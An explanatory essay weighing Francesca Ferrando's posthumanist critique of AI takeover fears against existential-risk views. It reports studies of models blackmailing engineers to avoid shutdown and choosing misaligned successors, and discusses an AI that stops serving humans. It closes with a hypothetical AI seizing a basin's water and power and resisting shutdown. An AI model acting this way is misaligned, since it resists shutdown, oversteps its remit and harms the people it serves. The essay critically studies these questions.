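# Francesca Ferrando on AI takeover fears, existential risk and the decentering of the human

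## Who Ferrando is and what philosophical posthumanism holds

Francesca Ferrando (they/them) is an Italian-born philosopher at New York University who writes about posthumanism, a family of philosophies that question the special place Western thought has given to humans. Ferrando has applied posthumanism to artificial intelligence since their doctoral research, and since 2019 to the fear that AI systems will take control of the planet. They argue that this fear rests on the assumption that humans are in charge and should be, whereas people who dismiss it often think the machines are too weak or too far off to worry about.

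Ferrando studied literature and philosophy in Turin and gender studies in Utrecht, where the feminist philosopher Rosi Braidotti supervised them, and then took a doctorate at Roma Tre University. Their dissertation, *The Posthuman*, includes a survey, which is rare in a philosophy thesis. Between October 2010 and January 2011 Ferrando worked at the University of Reading with Kevin Warwick, an engineer who had put electronic implants into his own body, and more than a hundred students and researchers there answered a questionnaire on AI and gender. Ferrando was already uneasy that AI would become a new "other" that people could use to reassure themselves that they were the real humans. *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms* (Ferrando, 2013) sets out to distinguish the movements that share the word "posthuman", and has since been translated into eight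 languages. *Philosophical Posthumanism* (2019) is the book-length statement of Ferrando's position. Ferrando has taught at NYU since 2014, as an adjunct assistant professor in Liberal Studies, and co-founded the Global Posthuman Network.

### The writings on AI

AI is a small part of Ferrando's work, and the earliest of the relevant texts is mainly about religion. *The Posthuman Divine* (Ferrando, 2020) introduced a special issue of the journal *Sophia* (the volume is dated 2019, but the article went online in January 2020). In it, Ferrando wonders whether a robot could be a prophet, and whether a Christian church could baptise one if paradise is open only to humans. Only one sentence addresses AI takeover. Ferrando names Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as people who fear that AI could take over, and replies that it already has, since most people in post-industrial societies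 spend more time with screens than with each other.

The main text is Ferrando's five-page essay "Who is Afraid of Artificial Intelligence? A Posthumanist Take on the AI Takeover Scenario". It appeared in *HumaniTies and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which Grunert, Craglia and colleagues edited for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Ferrando had lectured at the Commission under the same main title that January. The book came out of the Centre's Science and Art project, and its contributors include artists, curators, philosophers and a theoretical physicist. This setting helps explain the essay's choice of sources. Of its fourteen references, two are press reports of Elon Musk's remarks, others deal with surveillance, addictive apps and biased algorithms, and none is AI safety research.

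Ferrando returned to AI takeover in *The Art of Being Posthuman*, which Polity published in December 2023. The book consists of eight "meditations", a form clearly indebted to Descartes. The sixth is called "Technological Enhancement", and the table of contents on Ferrando's website lists "AI Takeover" among its topics, along with "Techno-Enchantment" and "Enlightened Robots". In a review of the book, Maio (2024) reports that Ferrando first credits technology with a positive effect on people's lives in this meditation, then considers its risks, including a possible AI takeover, and then discusses whether technological entities have any awareness. In Maio's account, the book treats takeover as a real possibility. This is in slight tension with Ferrando's 2022 essay, which calls the takeover story an "anthropocentric tale", but one clause in a reviewer's summary is not enough to establish what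 Ferrando believes.

N. B. Afanasov's Russian translation of the essay, Ferrando (2025), *Кто боится искусственного интеллекта?*, appeared in the philosophy journal *Chelovek* with Ferrando's consent. It mistranslates the maxim "words create worlds", on which much of the essay relies, as "words create words". The English abstract, Ferrando (2025), *Who is afraid of artificial intelligence?*, is also more confident than the text it summarises. Ferrando originally wrote that the dreaded enemy "may not be AI" but the human intentions behind it, while the abstract calls those intentions "the real source of danger". Otherwise, only the language of the 2025 publication is new. Ferrando's stated position on takeover therefore dates from between 2019 and 2023, before the newest AI systems, and the central essay dates from the year ChatGPT was released to the public.

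### Three layers

In the 2019 book, Ferrando defines philosophical posthumanism as "a philosophy of mediation" that discards confrontational dualisms and inherited hierarchies. It is a theory of what exists and how we know it, and also an ethics. Ferrando divides it into post-humanism, post-anthropocentrism and post-dualism, where each hyphenated "post" marks a different thing to leave behind.

Post-humanism gives up the idea that one kind of person can stand for everyone. According to *Theory, Culture & Society*'s review, *Francesca Ferrando, 'Philosophical Posthumanism'*, experiences are plural, and no universal "human experience" underlies them. Ferrando's plainest example is chattel slavery, in which owners bought and sold people who were biologically as human as themselves. Belonging to the species did not secure the status of a human being.

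A humanist can answer that slavery was a failure to apply humanism, and that the cure is to apply it to everybody. Ferrando's reply, which Kilbourn's review of *Francesca Ferrando, Philosophical Posthumanism* helps to reconstruct, relies on the classification of *Homo sapiens* as the animal that has to recognise itself as human in order to be human. If the status depends on recognition, those who already hold it can refuse it to others, and some people will always count as more human than the rest. The dissertation describes a human status that has regularly been "switched on and off" through history. The reply works against any definition of the human that somebody has to administer, but less well against a humanist who grants the status at birth, with no further test.

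The second layer, post-anthropocentrism, extends the criticism beyond the human species. Its standard target is the Great Chain of Being, a medieval ranking of everything that exists, with roots in Plato, Aristotle and the Old Testament. Ferrando lists its order as minerals at the bottom, then plants, animals, humans and angels, who are nearest to God. Post-anthropocentric thinkers reject the ranking itself, so they would not simply move whales up or put a superintelligent computer at the top. Ferrando also holds that ranking humans over animals shaped the ranking of some humans over others by sex, race and class. In the short 2013 article, Ferrando asserts this link more than argues for it, and it would take a historian to establish it.

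Post-dualism concerns the habit Ferrando finds behind both rankings, which is dividing the world into absolute pairs such as self and other, or human and machine, usually with one side on top. The 2022 essay uses the example of a subway ride where nearly every passenger is looking at a phone. The phone stores their memories, runs their friendships and sells data about their habits to advertisers, and Ferrando asks where the "I" ends and the phone begins. Ferrando considers the lack of a clear answer reason enough to distrust a story about "us" against "them".

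Ferrando still sees differences between people and machines, but rejects the assumption that a difference must mean an absolute divide or a hierarchy. In the dissertation, Ferrando treats AI as another type of intelligence that cannot be reduced to the human range, and faults the field's founders for taking human thinking as the model of all thinking.

### The other people who say "posthuman"

Transhumanism is the movement to enhance human beings through science and technology. Its supporters look to regenerative medicine, radical life extension, mind uploading and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Some of them use "posthuman" for future beings so altered that the word "human" no longer fits. Ferrando instead uses the term for a way of understanding what people are now. Since every person already exists through a web of other things, Ferrando can say that humans are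 already posthuman, even without enhancement.

The two movements also have different origins. Ferrando traces transhumanism to the Enlightenment, with its trust in reason and progress, and calls it an "ultra-humanism"; posthumanism comes out of postmodern philosophy and feminist theory. They differ in practice on space travel. Ferrando writes that posthumanists can discuss migration to other planets but cannot support space "colonization", a word transhumanists often use, because of what colonisation has meant on Earth. As early as 2013, Ferrando rejected both the fear of machines as an alien "other" and the near-religious hope that machines will carry humanity into a life beyond biology. In the essay on takeover, Ferrando again warns against both "anthropocentric fears" and "transhumanist excitements".

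Ferrando mainly criticizes transhumanists for talking about "the human" as if it were the same for everyone, with little attention to who has been left out. This criticism is too broad, because Ferrando's own survey of the movement includes democratic transhumanists, who want equal access to enhancement precisely because unequal access would follow lines of class, race and sex. Transhumanism and philosophical posthumanism also overlap. Wirtz (2021), in *The Hidden Religious Dimension of Posthumanism*, credits Ferrando with showing that the two are connected in many ways but still need to be sharply distinguished. Kilbourn notes that Ferrando, in the 2019 book, makes room within philosophical posthumanism for transhumanist reflection on how the species may evolve. Nikola Danaylov, who runs the Singularity Weblog, called the book the best on transhumanism he had read.

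### What "decentering the human" means

Ferrando calls the general programme "de-centering the human", by which they mean that there should be many shifting centres of interest, with humans among them. A hostile reader could take the phrase as a wish to get rid of people or to hand the world over to something better. Ferrando explicitly rules out the second reading, writing that human primacy "is not to be replaced with other types of primacies", such as the primacy of machines.

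The first reading is also wrong, and here Ferrando disagrees with the antihumanists, who took up the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of the "death of Man". Foucault meant the death of an idea, but Ferrando rejects even that. Posthumanism does not rely on a "symbolic death", partly because dead/alive is another rigid pair, and partly because declaring old hierarchies dead does not make them disappear. Kilbourn reports that near the end of the 2019 book, Ferrando asks whether it is time to say goodbye to the human and answers "Not yet."

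The sentences around that "yet" concern people's attachment to "a known term, a familiar concept", so what might one day disappear is a word and the idea attached to it, not the human population, although the "yet" sounds ominous out of context. Ferrando in fact appeals to human welfare, arguing that people belong to an ecosystem and suffer too when they damage it. A human-centred reader could accept that argument without changing their outlook.

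Decentering the human makes it harder to decide what to do when the interests of people and other beings conflict. A ranking of beings would settle such conflicts, even if unjustly. Ferrando, who calls non-human differences "as compelling as the human ones", needs another way to settle them, and the 2013 article offers none. Kilbourn also notes the irony that only humans are in a position to renounce their species' privilege, so renouncing it is itself rather exceptional. Ferrando concedes a version of this in the dissertation, acknowledging that posthumanist theory is written by humans and for humans.

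### Two meanings of "existential"

Comparing Ferrando's views with those of people who fear advanced AI requires three terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, or what is good; researchers worry that a capable system with the wrong goals could resist correction. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Because extinction would eliminate that future, longtermists tend to rank reducing existential risks among their highest priorities.

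The word "existential" in "existential risk" refers to survival. An asteroid on course for Earth is existential in this sense whether or not anybody has thought about it. The older philosophical sense concerns how one exists, and as what. A person who loses their faith may face an existential crisis in this sense while physically safe.

Ferrando writes mostly in the second sense. The 2023 book develops existential posthumanism, a practice of self-inquiry for daily life. It starts from the question "Who am I?", which Ferrando ties to where, when and why "we" are. In the essay, Ferrando describes technology as part of an "existential revealing", an idea that draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. He thought that a technology does a job and also shapes how the world appears to us. His example was a power station on the Rhine, which makes the river appear as a supply of energy. Ferrando's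 term "existential awareness" is related to this idea.

Ferrando does discuss survival. The essay remarks that the technosphere will outlast human extinction, and it closes by asking what can save humanity. Kilbourn also quotes a passage on the sixth mass extinction from the 2019 book. But that passage is about the deaths of other species, and the devastation Ferrando describes in the essay is ecological, with greed for capital as a major cause. The essay does not try to estimate how likely AI is to kill everyone, though readers from AI safety will expect it to because "existential" and "AI takeover" appear a few lines apart.

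This is despite Ferrando's contact with people who use the word the other way. On 29 December 2019 Ferrando posted "The Near Future and the Transhuman", a video of their interview with Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the Nobel Prize's *Nobel Week Dialogue* page, Sandberg's research covers existential risk and the management of unlikely disasters with very large effects. Ferrando also sits on an advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit that aims to help humanity survive existential risks. When Ferrando was a guest for two hours in January 2021, Danaylov's list of the subjects covered, in *Francesca Ferrando on Philosophical Posthumanism*, included Greek mythology, the definitions of humanism and its successors, the belief that technology can solve everything, and Heidegger, but not AI takeover.

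## Why Ferrando thinks the fear of an AI takeover is human-centred

Ferrando's case against the takeover story takes up about two pages of the 2022 essay and contains two independent arguments. The first, about power, is that people who tell the story imagine that humans rule the planet and might lose that position to machines. The second, about self-fulfilling prophecy, is that treating AI as an enemy helps to make it one.

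### The ontological crown

Ferrando boils the story down to a single warning: "we" humans may soon lose the "ontological crown", so watch out. Ontology is the study of what exists, and the crown is humanity's supposed place at the top of it. Ferrando adds a blunter gloss, "the dominion of the planet". The essay has no numbered premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The takeover story divides the world into "us", the humans, and "them", the machines.
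2. In the story, "we" rule the planet and the machines threaten to end that rule.
3. Many humans never had a share in ruling, because racism, sexism and other exclusions kept them out.
4. The human/machine division belongs to a family of absolute divisions that have helped some people to dominate others.
5. Repeating such a division helps to keep the domination going.

Ferrando concludes that people should take the AI takeover story apart instead of repeating it, but does not argue in the essay that AI systems could never take control.

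There is some evidence that the us-and-them framing extends beyond films and newspapers. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Many of the papers define AI in terms of competition with humans, often starting from the Turing test, and few discuss infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. These findings closely match Ferrando's complaint. But the sample probably misses much of the technical research, because Bareis and colleagues searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, and they acknowledge that most writing in the field isn't peer-reviewed.

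In Ferrando's version of the story, the machines act like servants while they silently rob their masters. This picture goes back at least to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rebel and kill nearly everyone. The play introduced the word "robot", which comes from a Czech word for forced labour. Still, a person can fear that a machine will kill them without ever having thought of themselves as its master, or as the ruler of anything.

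Ferrando's most original premise is about exclusion. Ferrando complains that the story leaves out which humans could lose their throne. Those whom racism or sexism shut out of power "cannot lose the crown, since they were never accorded access to it". This is right about power, but people have other things to lose. An AI system that killed everybody would also kill a garment worker in Dhaka who has no dominion over the planet, and that worker might lose their job much sooner. Ferrando mentions technological unemployment at the beginning of the essay, so they know that machines can harm people who never held power.

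The question "Which humans?" applies better to the remedy. People who fear a takeover usually want humans to stay in control of AI, but few humans control it now, so for most of the world's population "human control" would mean control by other people. A small number of developed countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital, according to World Bank figures that Qing Yuan (2026) cites in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*.

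The divisions Ferrando lists include nature/culture, male/female, white/black, West/East and hetero/gay, with self/other, us/them and right/wrong underlying them. Right/wrong is an odd inclusion, because Ferrando relies on it when they hold that oppression is wrong. Ferrando rejects only absolute divisions, so the distinction between right and wrong can survive. But so can a modest distinction between people and machines, and the worry about takeover requires nothing more. Somebody can keep half their memories on a phone, like Ferrando's subway passengers, and still object when the software works against them.

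### A suspect origin and a real danger

Machines might be dangerous even if Ferrando is right that people fear them because they are used to ruling and expect their servants to revolt. The slaveholders of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had shameful reasons for fearing an uprising, but one came in 1791. Philosophers call dismissing a belief because of its origin the genetic fallacy.

Ferrando could use the same example in reply. The slaveholders were in danger because of how they ruled, and the just solution was to free the people they had enslaved rather than guard them better. So the origin of a fear can greatly affect how one should respond to it. Whether this applies to AI depends on whether AI systems have anything like a grievance, and Ferrando does not argue in the essay that they do.

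Where a belief comes from also matters when little else supports it. If journalists and film-makers would tell the takeover story whether or not it was true, its popularity is no evidence for it. This is a fair point against Musk's remarks to the press, which make up most of what Ferrando discusses. It does not weaken evidence about how AI systems behave, and researchers have gathered far more of that evidence since 2022.

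### A warning from Beijing

Ferrando writes that the fear-based scenario is "very popular in Western countries", though they do not claim that it is found only there. The fear also appears in China's recent debate, so it is hard to maintain that it is chiefly Western, as the remark suggests. In the *Qiushi* essay of 16 November 2026, Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi* ran the passage again in an extract eleven days later.

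The LessWrong contributor jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing Yuan also does not call for slowing down.

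The AI researcher Zeng Yi had come closer to that in January, in a *People's Daily* conversation with the newspaper's commentator Peng Fei (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Zeng would rather slow the pace a little and make the foundations safe than rush society into irreversible danger. Zeng also hopes that a superintelligent system could develop its own empathy and altruism instead of merely obeying rules that people give it. This hope shows that someone can fear loss of control without the hostility that Ferrando criticises.

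Ferrando could drop the claim that the fear is Western and still call it human-centred. A companion extract in *Qiushi* is clearly human-centred. It repeats Xi Jinping's call for a "people-centred" approach, demands that AI always remain under human control, and compares it to a fast horse that people must learn to ride. The idea of an intelligence explosion also reached China from abroad, since the British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term in 1965. But the broader claim explains less. If American entrepreneurs and Chinese party theorists both fear losing control of AI, they may do so because they share a human-centred outlook or because they face the same danger.

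### How AI has "already taken over"

Ferrando denies that technology is separate from people in the way that *Qiushi*'s horse is separate from its rider. This view underlies their most provocative claim, repeated from the 2020 article, that AI has already taken over. They call the claim a "wake-up call" and insist that it is not neutral and that nobody should simply accept the situation. As evidence, they point to everyday dependence. The commercial food chain relies heavily on AI, much of humanity could not survive without electricity and machines, and some babies learn to say "ipad" before "mom". Ferrando also cites the May 2021 cyberattack on the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, as a sign of how vulnerable such dependence makes people.

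This changes what "take over" means. In the scenario Musk fears, AI systems decide what happens to humans. In Ferrando's subway example, people depend on devices, and the companies behind the devices make many of the decisions. The Russian translation happens to reflect this difference. In the section heading, AI has carried out a *perevorot*, a coup or upheaval, while in the sentence below it AI has only "prevailed". The pipeline attack does not really fit either meaning, since the attackers were people who wanted a ransom. Even so, the more people depend on a system, the harder it is to switch off, so Ferrando could say that the kind of takeover Musk fears would begin with the kind they describe.

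In the 2023 book, Ferrando calls the underlying mistake "techno-enchantment", which means seeing technology as a power separate from humans that will save or destroy them. The essay describes something similar in supernatural images, presenting technology as a spectre that haunts humans, a "techno-Medusa" whose gaze hypnotises them, and a substitute for the God whom Nietzsche declared dead, because it is always watching. On this view, people who wait for superintelligence to abolish death and people who wait for it to kill everyone both overlook the people who build, own and sell it.

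That describes much talk about AI, but it doesn't fit an engineer who tests what a particular system does when somebody tries to shut it down very well. Ferrando's own imagery of spectres and Medusas is also rather enchanting.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Ferrando's argument about self-fulfilling prophecies starts from the maxim that words create worlds. In Ferrando's view, films and news stories are today's mythologies, and people use them to make the future. By repeating that AI is the enemy, people create the enemy they dread, though that enemy may turn out to be the intentions of AI's developers rather than AI itself. Ferrando calls the risk of such prophecies "well demonstrated" and cites an encyclopedia entry by the sociologist Michael Biggs.

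Biggs's entry also covers self-defeating prophecies. People who believe a warning sometimes prevent what it predicts, as programmers did when they repaired old software before 2000. Ferrando therefore needs a reason to think that takeover stories tend to come true rather than prevent what they predict, and offers Elon Musk as that reason.

Musk considers AI a real threat and wants a regulatory body to oversee the development of superintelligence. Ferrando agrees that such a body is "certainly needed". But Musk thinks that regulation will not be enough, and that without technology to connect brains to computers, humans risk becoming the "house pets" of AI. (Ferrando takes that line from a 2020 article in *The Independent*.) Neuralink, which Musk co-founded in 2016, is developing brain implants partly for this reason. Ferrando sums up the reasoning as "become technology, or die out".

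Ferrando does not object to implants themselves, and mentions that deep brain stimulation already helps people with Parkinson's disease and some forms of depression. But they reject fear as the reason for adopting implants. A company that connects brains to computers gains access to neuronal activity, and Ferrando recalls the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. A person who accepts an implant to stay free of AI might therefore give a private firm access to data from their brain.

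Musk's fear that humans will become "house pets" also reflects humans' place above other animals, because he dreads humans being treated the way they treat animals they like. Neuralink tested its implants on pigs and monkeys before it put one into a person in January 2024. The 2022 essay does not mention these animals, but Ferrando's post-anthropocentrism easily supports criticizing a company that experimented on other species to save humans from becoming pets.

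Neuralink, however, is not a very good example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Musk predicted that AI would rule over people, but so far Neuralink is a company whose first users were people with paralysis. Ferrando may be right to worry about their data, but misuse of it would be a harmful side effect of Musk's fear rather than its fulfilment. OpenAI would have been a better example. Musk co-founded it in 2015, partly because he feared what Google might do with advanced AI, and it went on to build some of the most powerful AI systems in the world. In that case, fear of a dangerous technology helped to produce it through human intentions, as Ferrando's argument requires.

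Fear can also lead people to hold a technology back. Ferrando writes that fear should never drive "technological induction into society", which rules out adopting a technology out of fear but not restricting one. Their support for a regulator fits that reading. Ferrando and Musk also agree more than the essay's tone suggests, since both want somebody to oversee superintelligence.

### When AI systems learn from the stories

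AI researchers have recently tested a different way takeover stories might come true. A language model first learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. The text includes science fiction and safety research about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, and the model might draw on these depictions when it plays the part of an AI assistant.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most writing about AI, as well as writing about unfriendly non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's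 documents showed AI systems misbehaving when the stakes were high, and the other's showed them behaving well.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The synthetic documents described situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back another 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action.

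| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model comes closest to a test of the prophecy, because its training data left out the usual stories. It behaved better, but the filter also removed neutral and friendly writing about AI, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the frightening kind. Adding stories of misbehaviour had little effect, and none on the held-back scenarios. After further training as an assistant, the model trained on these stories even behaved better than the ordinary one, although such documents had a more lasting effect when the researchers added them late in pretraining.

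Good examples made by far the biggest difference. When both models had the same further training and were instructed to be helpful and harmless, the one trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. Many of these examples describe an AI system that considers the harmful option and rejects it. If people simply stopped talking about takeover, future models would lose these examples too. The tests used small models choosing between two written answers, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

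Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied much larger models at the AI company Anthropic. In a fictional test scenario, some of the company's Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues think the model read the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act, an expectation it most likely got from science fiction. They trained a model on documents about the character they wanted Claude to have and on stories of AI systems behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

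Anthropic's public summary was simpler. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The researchers did not test this by retraining the model without such text. They also put much of the blame on their own safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and did not prepare Claude to act on its own. When they trained Claude on conversations in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas, misalignment on this kind of test fell almost to zero.

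*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that took on the traits of even human characters after further training on 6,000 stories about them, especially when the characters resembled the AI assistant. Improving only the stories about AI may therefore not be enough, and the line between human and machine is less clear here than in the takeover story.

These experiments support "words create worlds", but through a different mechanism from Ferrando's. In the essay, stories frighten people, fear shapes their intentions, and their intentions shape the technology. In the experiments, the text changes the model directly, without anyone having to believe it or be afraid. Ferrando suspects that the real enemy is human intentions, whereas Claude blackmailed engineers against the wishes of the people who had trained it. Somebody who accepts these results therefore has more reason to worry about AI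 systems themselves. Ferrando could reply that people are still responsible because they chose the training text and decided to release the model, although the fault in this case was an oversight and not a bad intention.

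## Coexistence with AI and existential awareness

Ferrando wants people to replace the AI takeover story with one in which humans and machines live together. Ferrando's argument for coexistence begins with an account of what technology is, much of it taken from Heidegger's essay "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954).

### Technology as bringing into existence

Heidegger accepted as correct the ordinary view that technology is a set of tools people use to get what they want, but he thought it left out the main thing. In ancient Greek, *techne* covered the skills of craftsmen and artists, and it belonged to *poiesis*, bringing something into existence. A silversmith who makes a chalice brings into view something that was only possible before. Heidegger therefore called technology a way of revealing.

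*Who Are We in the 21st Century?* (2024), Ferrando's short summary of the 2023 book, likewise describes technology as the passage from potentiality to actuality. People make that passage too, partly through what they build. In a 2024 review of the book for the *Journal of Posthumanism*, Stefano Rozzoni quotes the conclusion Ferrando draws in the sixth meditation: technology is "not something we use but something we are". Ferrando reasons that if humans and machines belong to one process of bringing things into existence, they coevolve and have no need to compete.

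Heidegger reserved the word *poiesis* for nature and older crafts, such as the making of a silver chalice. He wrote that modern technology instead "challenges" the world to supply energy and materials, as a power station does to the Rhine. A data centre is much more like the power station than the chalice. Ferrando knows this danger, and complains in the 2022 essay that business now turns biology into data, but still applies the hopeful word *poiesis* to both kinds of technology.

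The second problem is that coevolution doesn't exclude competition. Biologists use the term for flowers and bees, but also for parasites and their hosts, which evolve in competition with each other. In the 2024 summary, Ferrando writes that humans are still here because of their respect for others, not because of others' extinction. That is hard to reconcile with the many large mammals that disappeared after people reached Australia and the Americas. Coevolution shows that humans and machines shape each other, but not whether they do so peacefully.

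### Dignity for machines

People can live alongside machines and still treat them as rubbish, so Ferrando adds an ethical idea, existential dignity. Shah (2024), in *Identity, technology and ethics in modern era*, explains it as the intrinsic value all beings have because they can exist and interact meaningfully with their environment. Ferrando attributes it to roses, volcanoes, interstellar probes and advanced AI, among others. In the 2023 book, Ferrando calls the technological version "techno-dignity".

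One of Ferrando's examples is Sophia, a humanoid robot to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in October 2017, announcing it at an investment conference in Riyadh. The example is awkward because Saudi women could not yet drive at the time and migrant workers had little hope of becoming citizens. Ferrando's question about the takeover story, "which humans?", applies here too. In a second review, for the Nepali newspaper *Republica*, Shah asks whether an AI's citizenship would rank below a human's. Sophia, at least on paper, received a citizenship that many people living in Saudi Arabia could not get.

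It is also unclear what techno-dignity would forbid. Dignity in Ferrando's sense extends to volcanoes, which cannot vote or own property, so it can't amount to a citizen's rights. It might mean that people should not make and discard things carelessly. That would be a sensible rule for phones, but it wouldn't settle whether switching off an AI system wrongs it.

### What "already aware" means

Ferrando uses "existential awareness" to mean both an awareness that belongs to everything that exists and the achievement of realising that no being is absolutely separate from the rest. Rozzoni quotes the book's definition of existential posthumanism as a path of self-enquiry "aimed at full existential awareness". This must refer to the second meaning, because everyone already has awareness in the first sense.

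Ferrando's claim about machines uses the first sense. In the essay for Grunert and colleagues, they write that nobody has to wait for a superintelligent AI for technology to be aware, because "Awareness is the mark of existence". The premises are that whatever exists is aware and that technology exists. The argument is valid, but it depends mainly on the first premise, which Ferrando does not defend in the essay. In the 2024 summary, the mark of existence is *self*-awareness, a stronger claim with no more support.

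The 2020 article gives a better idea of the premise's origins. In it, Ferrando draws on Advaita Vedanta, a school of Indian philosophy that distinguishes waking, dreaming and deep sleep and holds that awareness remains constant through all three. A person in dreamless sleep has no thoughts or perceptions. If awareness continues even then, it doesn't depend on thinking, so a phone can't be denied awareness just because it doesn't think. This removes an objection, but it gives no reason to believe that the phone is aware unless one is already persuaded that a single awareness underlies everything.

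People who hear that AI is "already aware" will probably take it to mean something else, so it helps to separate four things.

| | Meaning | What would show that an AI system has it |
|---|---|---|
| Existential awareness (first sense) | An awareness that belongs to whatever exists | The fact that the system exists |
| Sentience | The capacity to feel, for example pain or pleasure | Researchers have no agreed test |
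| Intelligence | The ability to solve problems and reach goals | Its performance on tasks |
| Self-report | What a system outputs about its own states | A transcript, which shows only that it produced the words |

Ferrando seems to accept that awareness and sentience differ. In the 2020 article, technology is aware today, but "sentient robots" belong to a future in which they will most likely live alongside humans, plants and minerals.

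Ferrando is less careful about self-report. In the same article, they write that "some could point out" that Sophia is on some level already enlightened, because most of its answers in public debates express concern for justice among many species. But Hanson Robotics, which built Sophia, has acknowledged that people write some of its lines, so these answers may reflect only a writer's interest in ecology. Even unscripted answers are weak evidence. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that a chatbot was sentient, partly because it produced sentences about a fear of being switched off, but it had learned from vast amounts of text by people who fear death.

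The claim that technology is aware gives no information about any particular AI system. It applies equally to a toaster, to a language model before and after training, and to models that do and don't deceive their users. No observation could count for or against it. It also leaves open what exactly is aware, since one model can run as thousands of copies on chips in several countries. Ferrando might reply that this question assumes the separateness they reject, but anyone who wanted to protect an AI system would still have to know where it begins and ends.

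The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles, who also distrusts human-centred thinking, attributes cognition to all living beings but only some artificial ones, according to *Bacteria to AI*, the British Society for Literature and Science's review of her book of that name. That limit makes her view more useful here, because a person can ask which artificial ones qualify and look for evidence. GC Digital Initiatives' *There is a question more important than "Does AI have consciousness?"* (2026) contains an argument closer to Ferrando's: if consciousness means the ability to know one's own body or state, then AI is already conscious. The conclusion follows from that definition, but the definition also makes a laptop that displays its battery level conscious.

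### The enlightened AI and the golden cage

In the "Enlightened Robots" passage of the sixth meditation, Ferrando imagines an advanced AI that, out of compassion for the planet, stops serving humans. The plot is that of *R.U.R.*, but the motive is different, because Ferrando's AI refuses to take part in the harm that humans are doing to themselves and everything else.

This picture is attractive, and it corrects the assumption that a disobedient machine must be hostile, since engineers who refuse to build a weapon also disobey. But Ferrando points out elsewhere that much of humanity could not survive without machines, so an AI that simply stopped working could kill a great many people even if it were not hostile.

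The passage is also hard to reconcile with Ferrando's claim in the 2024 summary that ethical AI "cannot emerge from unethical societies". The enlightened AI comes from a society that is devastating the planet, yet it turns out kinder than its makers. One could reply that even an unethical society preserves a good deal of wisdom in its books, and that an AI could learn from it, but then Ferrando's claim is too strong.

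In the "Golden Cage" passage, Ferrando considers whether keeping AI in isolated data centres may help bring about the takeover people fear. The reasoning presumably resembles that of the self-fulfilling prophecy, in that people who wall AI off as an enemy give it no experience of living with others. This argument depends on isolation affecting the AI in some way. Isolation could make an AI resentful only if it has feelings, but it could leave any AI badly informed about the beings its actions affect. The second effect is more plausible, and it supports giving AI systems good information about the world, but not necessarily control over anything in it. Isolation also limits what a badly behaved system can reach, whatever caused the bad behaviour.

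### A river, a city and a compassionate AI

Ferrando's enlightened AI only refuses, but suppose another goes further. It runs the reservoirs and electricity grid of a dry river basin where several million people live, and it concludes that the cities are killing the river. It cuts their water by a third to refill a delta that dried up decades ago, and diverts some of their electricity to the pumps. The fish and birds return. Hospitals switch to generators, and wealthy households install water tanks, while people in the poorest districts queue at standpipes.

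This is coexistence only in a limited sense. Humans, birds and machines all remain in the basin, but the AI makes the decisions and everyone else has to adapt. That is a small-scale AI takeover, even though the AI is compassionate. Its compassion may even make things worse. The delta would dry up again if people switched the AI off, so an AI that cares deeply about the delta has a reason to stop them.

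Ferrando should object too. They reject human primacy on the condition that no other primacy replaces it, and they ask people to see themselves as part of what exists, "not in charge of it". The same condition must apply to the AI. How it manages its own consumption would be an early sign of whether it meets that condition, since data centres also need power and often water for cooling. If it cut the hospitals' supply before its own, it would be giving itself the primacy that Ferrando denies to humans.

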